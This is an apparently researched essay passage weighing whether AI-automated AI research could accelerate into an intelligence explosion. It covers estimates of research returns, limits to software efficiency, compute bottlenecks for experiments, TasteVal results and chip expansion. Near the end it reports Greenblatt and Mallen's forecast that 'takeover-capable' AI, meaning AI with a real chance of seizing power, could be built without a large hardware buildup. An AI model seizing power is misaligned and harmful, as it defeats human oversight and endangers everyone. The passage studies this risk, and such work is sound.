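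Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For new tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI completes in half of its attempts. This has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend due to increased computing power, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

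Both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it only reflects the ranges chosen for the inputs. The pace of efficiency gains mattered most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs.

The hardware argument assumes AI that can do everything a human researcher can, so only the condition on efficiency would still have to be met. That condition held in 56% of the simulations. However, Tadepalli's model always leaves some tasks to people, and Tadepalli says that studying full automation would require a different model.

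| Source | What the estimate covers | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | AI software on fixed hardware | – | 0.5–2 |
| *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* | AI software on fixed hardware | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
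| Tadepalli | Efficiency, from four measurements | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and it comes from a period when hardware was growing quickly. The estimates agree partly because they share evidence. Davidson and Houlden start from image recognition, which is also one of the four measurements that Tadepalli pools. On this evidence, research would be about as likely to accelerate as not.

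### How long would acceleration last?

If r starts above 1, it can't stay there forever, because research can't improve software that is already as good as possible. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at this limit. Under that assumption, an r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, while one that starts at 3.6 stays above 1 for almost three-quarters of them.

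They estimate a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten would. For comparison, going from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three years, and going from ChatGPT to o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, took another three. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, with both hardware and software improving, so getting three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software progress.

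Most of this comes from the initial speed-up. In Davidson and Houlden's middle estimates, software improves eight times as fast as before once AI takes over, and its limit is 44 doublings away. When all the middle estimates are put into their equations, the speed peaks after about eight doublings, only 16% above that initial eightfold rate. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with 32 times if the initial speed-up lasted all year. So the middle case gives a little over three years of progress in one, with hardly any acceleration. The more dramatic outcomes need a high r and a distant limit, or a much larger initial speed-up.

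The equation also assumes that each improvement immediately helps with the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "generation time" to mean the time an improvement takes to feed back into research. If this can't fall below some minimum, AI can improve only a limited number of times in a year, and capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

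Ord uses a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff to illustrate how a falling generation time can produce an explosion. In the model, computers double in speed after two years. The AIs running on them then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, the acceleration would end after about four years, but computers would still double in speed every month, becoming about a thousand times faster every ten months.

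Training is the most obvious source of delay, but Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten it. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut each run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their calculations, none of their probabilities changed by more than two percentage points.

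Developers can also improve the prompts and software around a model without retraining it. Ord agrees that some of these improvements take only seconds, but expects them to run out quickly if the model stays the same. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up until generation times reached their minimum, then continue at a steady and very fast rate, and finally level off as AI approached some other limit.

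### How much better could the software get?

Assuming that AI is as efficient as the brain from the start makes it harder to argue that faster research would keep accelerating itself. Suppose the first human-level program instead needs 10^18 FLOP/s. The world's hardware in late 2026 could run 100,000 copies. Ten doublings in efficiency would cut the requirement to 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, and raise the number of copies to 100 million. If AI starts at brain-level efficiency, all 100 million copies are available immediately, but those ten doublings can't add any more. Any further gains have to come from software that is more efficient than a brain.

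Davidson and Houlden think software could become vastly better than the brain at learning. A person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years, and they assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research would take 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore be a ten-thousandfold improvement. They then list ways in which human learning itself falls short:

- The brain has around 10^14 synapses but, if we count one piece of data per second, receives only about 10^9 pieces in thirty years. The rule that developers use to balance a language model's size against its training data would call for about two million times as many. Davidson and Houlden estimate a gain of 10 to 100,000 times from correcting this.
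- People spend little of their lives studying their own field, and most of their study material could be better. More relevant and better data could give a gain of 9 to 3,000 times.
- Brain signals travel slowly, and a synapse can adjust only to what happens near it. Removing such physical constraints might give 3 to 100 times.
- Combining the best features of different human brains, improving the way the brain learns, and letting minds share thoughts directly could each add a factor of at least 3.

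Multiplying the items together gives a range of 10^4 to 10^14. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap. Including the gap between AI and human learning puts the limit at 10^6 to 10^16 times better than the first AI that could automate AI research.

The list gives good reasons to think the brain isn't the best possible learner, but the size of the gap is guesswork. The largest item comes from applying a rule for language models to the brain, which works differently, and counting one piece of data per second ignores how much a person sees in that second. The gains would also far exceed anything AI developers have achieved so far. Researchers found that training efficiency for GPT-2 rose a hundredfold over three years, and Davidson and Houlden know of no period with a much larger gain.

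There may be less room to improve how efficiently AIs run than how efficiently they are trained. Davidson and Houlden's limits describe how much more capable a model could become with the same training computation. They think there may be much less scope for reaching the same capability with less computation, which is what would let more AIs run on the same chips. Even if AI has plenty of room to improve, research could therefore make AIs more capable without greatly increasing the number that can run.

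Brains, or software that matches them, might already be near the limit of how efficiently a mind can run. Brains use a lot of energy, which gives natural selection a reason to favour more efficient ways of thinking, and it has had a very long time to do so. Forethought cites a survey of ordinary algorithms in which close to half of the families had seen essentially no improvement in efficiency over several decades, at least on large problems. Mathematicians have proved that some algorithms can't be improved much. For instance, no program that sorts a list by comparing items two at a time can be fundamentally faster than the methods programmers already use.

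On the other hand, Carlsmith noted that much of the brain's activity may be redundant. Many AI improvements also come from finding a different way to do a task, so a limit on one method may not limit the task. For example, a programmer who knows that a list contains only whole numbers can sort it faster without comparing the numbers to each other.

If running a mind took at least 10^13 FLOP/s, software that already ran one on 10^15 FLOP/s could double in efficiency fewer than seven times. If r started at 1.2 and fell steadily towards zero over those doublings, it would drop below 1 after about one doubling. The world's hardware could eventually run 10 billion minds instead of 100 million, but efficiency gains would produce almost no acceleration along the way.

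### Is designing better minds too hard?

Naam has also argued that designing minds gets steeply harder as they become more intelligent. Many problems get steeply harder as they grow. For example, the time needed to find the shortest route through a set of cities can rise exponentially with the number of cities. Naam suggested that even if the difficulty of designing a mind rose only with the square of its intelligence, there would be no explosion.

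Naam defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research. Suppose a team with an intelligence of 1 can build a mind with an intelligence of 2, and the difficulty of building a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. The new mind can complete a project twice as hard as the team could, so its successor reaches only 2.8. The next reaches 3.4, the one after that 3.7, and none exceeds 4.

The essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this series levels off because each generation gets the same amount of computation. A project could give later generations more computation and keep making progress. Steep difficulty means that each step needs more computation, but it does not set an upper limit on intelligence.

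If each generation builds on earlier research instead of starting again, difficulty that rises with the square corresponds to β = 2 in the growth equation. With no duplicated work, λ = 1, so r is 0.5 and intelligence rises by the same amount every month. It has no upper limit, as Gwern says, but it doesn't explode either, which was Naam's main point. The measured values of r are mostly well above 0.5, so software research doesn't seem to have become harder this quickly so far. If difficulty rose exponentially, growth would be slower still.

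Gwern also questions whether theoretical results about hard problems apply to designing minds. These results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while engineers can often accept a good approximation. For example, by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Designing an AI may likewise not require a perfect solution.

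Gwern also argues that small advantages can matter a great deal. In 2016, the chess program Komodo had an expected score of 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his best, which Gwern calculates would win it about 99.8% of five-game matches. This is a good reason to think AI slightly better than people could have large effects, but those effects wouldn't require progress to accelerate.

### Can a trend establish sustained acceleration?

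Thorstad mainly objects that supporters of an intelligence explosion have not met the burden of proof. They predict that growth will keep accelerating while AI becomes many times more intelligent than people. That is an extraordinary claim, and a few encouraging trends are not enough to support it. Even a modest tendency for ideas to get harder to find could have a large effect after many rounds of improvement.

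Chalmers, the philosopher behind the proportionality thesis, expected a 10% increase in AI's abilities to lead to an increase of more than 10% in the next generation. He argued that small differences between people can have enormous results. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that Turing worked when computing was new and the easiest discoveries were still available. Many people may also have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so the example doesn't show that intelligence and design ability rise together.

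The estimates of r are better evidence than the example of one inventor, because they measure how research effort and results changed over many years. But they share the first weakness that Thorstad found in Chalmers's example: they cover only the progress AI has already made, and r could be quite different after a thousandfold improvement. Ord similarly concludes from the mathematics that we can't tell from returns over a limited period whether growth will eventually become infinite. For example, growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be alarming, but it would be consistent with several different futures.

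Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The largest number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power produced at best linear gains.

This argument is weaker than it looks because the shape of the growth depends on the scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. If a program's rating rises by the same number of points each year, its odds of beating a given opponent multiply by the same factor each year, so its progress is linear in rating but exponential in odds. METR's time horizon has a similar problem. It could become infinite if AI were perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even though the AI might still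 lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

Counting minds avoids some of this difficulty, but it doesn't tell us how much the extra minds would discover. Thorstad is similarly cautious about brain emulations, which are partly what Grace had in mind. Bostrom expected rapid progress after the first emulation, as programmers simplified it and copied other people's brains. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements could come quickly, but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. He notes that Bostrom also expected diminishing returns before long.

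## Would a shortage of computing power for experiments stop the acceleration?

If every AI chip in the world were running a mind, those minds would have no chips for their research. AI researchers use computing power to test ideas on small models and then to train the next large one. Grace only asked how many minds the hardware could run, so she didn't need to allow for this, but anyone arguing for an intelligence explosion does. Some estimates of whether research would accelerate also leave out the computing power needed for research. Tadepalli's simulations, for example, include the computing power that runs AI researchers but not what their experiments use.

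### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

Suppose a developer has 100 racks of chips. One rack runs one AI researcher, which designs one experiment a day, and each experiment occupies four racks for a day. If all 100 racks ran researchers, the developer would get 100 designs a day and have no racks left to test them. The developer does best with 20 racks for researchers and 80 for experiments, which gives 20 finished experiments a day.

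If better software let each rack run two researchers, the best division would be about 11 racks for researchers and 89 for experiments, and output would rise only from 20 to 22 experiments a day. Even if the researchers needed no hardware, the developer could finish only 25 a day. But if the software let each rack run two researchers and also halved the computing power that each experiment needs, output would double from 20 to 40 a day.

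The shortage gets worse as minds need less computing power to run, because more of them share the hardware left for experiments. On Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, half of the 50 million H100-equivalents of late 2026 could run 50 million minds, and the other half would give each mind half an H100-equivalent for experiments. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that it split its computing power that year roughly evenly between research and serving users. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers, each had about 850 H100-equivalents, 1,700 times as much as each of the 50 million minds would have. On Grace's median estimate of the brain's computing power, half of the late-2026 hardware could run only 50,000 minds, but each would have 500 H100-equivalents for experiments, which is not far from what each OpenAI researcher had.

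Developers already use most of their research computing for work other than training the models they release. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing that year went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, basic research, unreleased models and generating training data. Epoch AI found that final training runs also used less than half of the research computing at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

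Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power developers use to run AI researchers. In the AI 2027 forecast, Dean guessed that the leading company would use 35% of its computing power for its AI researchers' experiments and about 6% to run the researchers themselves. If the whole world divided its hardware this way, the chips of late 2026 could run 6 million minds on Carlsmith's estimate instead of 100 million, and each mind would have about three H100-equivalents for experiments.

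### How far could thinking alone speed up research?

In the example with racks, thinking can't replace experiments at all. Real researchers have some choice, since they can spend longer planning an experiment or run several and see what happens. Economists often represent this kind of choice with a production function:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1−a)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of research, L is the amount of thinking and C is the computing power for experiments. All three start at 1. The number a is the weight on thinking, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually state this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ).

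When σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and Y approaches (1−a)^(1/ρ) × C. Research can never go faster than this, however many or clever the minds doing it. The table gives the speed of research when C stays at 1 and a is 0.5.

| ρ | σ | 100 times the thinking | 100,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
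|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 316 | no ceiling |

A ceiling on the speed of research would eventually end any acceleration. Near that ceiling, more minds would add almost nothing, and progress would slow as ideas got harder to find.

Epoch AI has used evidence from manufacturing to argue that the ceiling could be low. One study put σ between labour and capital in American factories at 0.7, which would limit AI research to about five or six times its starting speed. Epoch AI concluded that a σ this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson discusses this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and reports that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2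 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times the starting speed.

Fixed computing power makes acceleration harder even when it sets no ceiling on the speed of research. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = L^a × C^(1−a), so doubling the amount of thinking multiplies the speed of research by only 2^a. This reduces the returns to research from r to a × r, which must be above 1 for research to accelerate.

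Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate *a* from how AI companies spend money. If a company spends well, the last dollar it spends on researchers is worth as much to it as the last dollar it spends on chips. If σ is also 1, each input's share of spending equals its exponent. They guess that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power and the rest on researchers, so *a* is about one-third.

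Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested a smaller penalty in comments on an essay he wrote with Mallen. He guessed, based partly on asking people, that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work 2.5 times more slowly, which makes *a* about 0.6. His first calculation favoured acceleration, but he later acknowledged a mistake in it. He had estimated that efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year while hardware grew fourfold and labour, adjusted for duplicated work, grew 1.6-fold. With those figures, the growth model gives an *r* of 1.5.

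| Source of r | r | Weight on thinking (a) | r with computing power fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, image recognition | 1.26 | 1/3 | 0.42 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1/3 | 0.63 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | 1/3 | 0.32 |
| Greenblatt's figures | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

All four results are below 1, so progress would slow down. The last is close enough to 1 that a small change in the inputs could reverse that conclusion. Greenblatt also guessed that doubling training efficiency slightly more than doubles the useful labour from the same chips, which would raise the last result to 0.99. Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 for r includes a reduction for fixed computing power, but it assumes that σ is 1, which Davidson now considers a little too optimistic.

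### What did AI companies do when computing got cheaper?

Factories are a poor guide to AI laboratories, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, training runs and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. They then estimated σ from how the companies responded to prices. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers and companies use 2% more of it per researcher, σ is 2.

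Their first specification treats computing power as the input and gives a σ of 2.58, which means thinking can easily replace computing power. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, and gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

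The same spending pattern can support both answers. Suppose the price of computation halves while wages stay the same, but the largest models need ten times as much computation. Each operation then costs half as much, while a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Suppose also that companies spend a growing share of their budgets on computing. If research progress depends on the number of operations, companies have shifted money towards an input that got cheaper, which suggests that computing can replace researchers. If it depends on the number of full-size experiments, they have spent more on an input that got more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

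Neither result is secure, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. But the estimate that final training took 10% of OpenAI's research computing implies that other research used nine times as much as final training, not a third as much. The two sources may define training differently. An error in the ratio would matter little if it were constant, but the ratio may have changed over the decade. The second specification is especially vulnerable because it effectively assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed.

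The first result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate chip prices. With a different method, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across all such checks, but this one moves the estimate from above 1 to below 1. The difference between 0.89 and 1 is not statistically significant.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on computing power mixed. It reads the available data as ruling out a software explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but says it's unclear whether experiments have to grow that way. On a fixed stock of hardware, training runs couldn't keep growing for long anyway. Experiments would then stop needing ever more computing power, though a developer could still run only a limited number at full size.

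To get better evidence, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

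### Can researchers get more from each experiment?

Davidson answers the bottleneck argument partly by pointing out that chips are only a means of running experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, training a model of a given ability takes half the computation, so a developer can run twice as many experiments on such models. Thinking and experiments would then both double on the same hardware, and σ would stop mattering, as in the example with racks, where halving the computation needed for experiments doubled output.

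A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and efficiency gains don't make those smaller. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips. If these experiments were a bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it hasn't. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.8, because the number of researchers was growing quickly at the same time and could have offset much of the loss.

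Researchers may also be able to learn more from small experiments. Developers already use results from small models to predict how larger ones will perform. As computing power grows, larger experiments also come to count as small. Epoch AI calculates that a company with a million H100-equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. But many of the largest past gains in training efficiency came from changes that help more at larger scales, and a small experiment could show little benefit from such a change.

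Davidson gives several reasons to distrust σ estimates from the wider economy:

- Economists typically measure σ when the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two. Applying the result to 100,000 times as much thinking is an enormous extrapolation.
- Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that suit what they have. A factory may take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might take days or weeks.
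- The estimates cover having more workers, not cleverer ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one (their median answer).

Davidson also thinks the ceilings are implausible. With unlimited superhuman researchers, a company could improve every part of its software, design much better experiments and stop bad ones early. He finds it hard to believe that these changes would speed up progress by less than a factor of 10, and doubts that the limit is below 30. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This estimate is mainly intuition about a situation nobody has seen, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

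One of his examples doesn't work on fixed hardware. He notes that a developer with infinitely many minds could have them do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so in principle thinking can fully replace computing power. But those minds would run on the same chips. On Carlsmith's and Moravec's estimates, a human-like mind would use 10^15 operations per second to do less than one calculation per second.

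Developers can improve AI in several ways, and they can choose those that need the fewest large experiments. For instance, they could focus on making existing models run faster, because many of those changes can be tested quickly. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this could produce a "growth spurt" that then stops. A program that already uses half of a chip's full speed can only get twice as fast. If a model's computation is split equally between two necessary processes and AI can improve only one, even eliminating that process's computation would only halve the total.

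Davidson put the chance of a software explosion despite limited computing power at 10% to 40%. He defined such an explosion as software improvements, made in less than a year and without more hardware, that are worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training computation.

### Tests of AI's judgment about experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI gets more from a fixed amount of computing power than people do. The benchmark consisted of eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model and each of 24 human experts had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, and decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI did all the programming, so that coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison.

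The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. In the production function, doubling this efficiency is like doubling C. Another year at the same rate would be like having 16 times as many chips for experiments, at least on problems like these.

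The models' final scores improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. So newer models reach a good result sooner, but don't get correspondingly further by the end. The models also relied on known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the research literature. A check of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs also found no new components.

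These problems are also easier than much of the work at a leading developer, because they fit on one chip and have quick, reliable scores. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models, which made the task more like research that has no perfect measure of success. The models' efficiency roughly halved, although with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant.

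One part of the study comes close to testing whether thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer while its experiments were running. It began to write down predictions and decide in advance when to abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement, and the total cost rose by 53%.

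A researcher who could predict every result wouldn't need experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continued, models would close 90% of it by about October 2030. That would save a lot of computing power. But the models were predicting further experiments on problems where they could already see earlier results, and predicting whether an entirely new training method will work is probably harder.

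*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which extra hardware made little difference. A research agent based on OpenAI's Codex repeated a set of projects on eight H100s instead of less powerful chips. Its papers' average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concluded that the agent's ability to design experiments was the limit. An agent that designs experiments poorly can't make much use of extra hardware, so a shortage of chips is likely to matter more as AI gets better at designing them.

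Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close the whole feedback loop is to sustaining itself without more computing power or people. In their model, progress would accelerate by itself if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. Developers were also adding chips quickly during that period, and with a fixed number of chips, each rise in AI capabilities might increase productivity less.

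### Building more chips

A shortage of chips would be less of a problem if AI helped to produce them. The argument from existing hardware doesn't cover new chips, but they could continue an explosion that software had started. More chips can run more minds, which moves research closer to its maximum speed, and more experiments, which raises that maximum. With a ρ of −0.2, unlimited thinking could make research at most 32 times as fast on the original hardware. With ten times as many chips for experiments, the limit would be 320 times.

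AI can increase the supply of chips directly, by designing better ones or helping to run factories. It can also earn money that its developer spends on hardware, which is already happening. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop of earning and spending could in principle accelerate even if AI did no research, because better AI would earn more money for training, which would produce better AI. So far, however, investors have supplied most of the money because they expect future profits.

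Past returns to research on computing hardware were high, with an r of about 5 to 7, so progress might accelerate quickly if AI could do all the work of improving chips. But Chan and colleagues note that even very clever designers would usually have to wait years for manufacturing and construction.

Switching existing factories to AI chips would be faster. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote their essay, AI accounted for about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and others. Using all of TSMC's most advanced capacity for AI would have increased its AI chip production almost sevenfold. AI chip sales have kept growing quickly since then, so the possible increase is probably smaller now.

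Money and electricity would also limit a rapid expansion. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, increasing the late-2026 stock tenfold would cost about $11 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. Without more efficient chips, this expansion would raise AI's electricity use from tens of gigawatts to hundreds. Better chips would reduce both figures, but power stations and data centres would still take time to build.

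Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which AI automates both software and hardware research. In the model, an explosion can occur even though some tasks remain hard to automate, if automation advances quickly enough in both fields. This makes an eventual explosion more plausible, but it would probably take years longer than one from software alone.

Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether AI would need all those extra chips to become dangerous. They call AI "takeover-capable" if it would have more than a 25% chance of seizing power, perhaps with human allies, in a world where nobody else had powerful AI. Assuming AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, they give about a 75% chance that developers could build such a system without first using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its trend, and about a 60% chance that they actually would. Greenblatt separately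 gives about a 50% chance that software alone could accelerate enough to produce roughly five extra years of progress in algorithms.

A commenter objected that AI has always advanced through more hardware, more spending and better algorithms together, and saw no reason for algorithms to start outpacing the other two. This is a good argument against assuming a software explosion. But Greenblatt and Mallen's 75% also includes cases without one, such as a single large jump in research speed, or a developer becoming rich enough to buy much of the existing chip supply.
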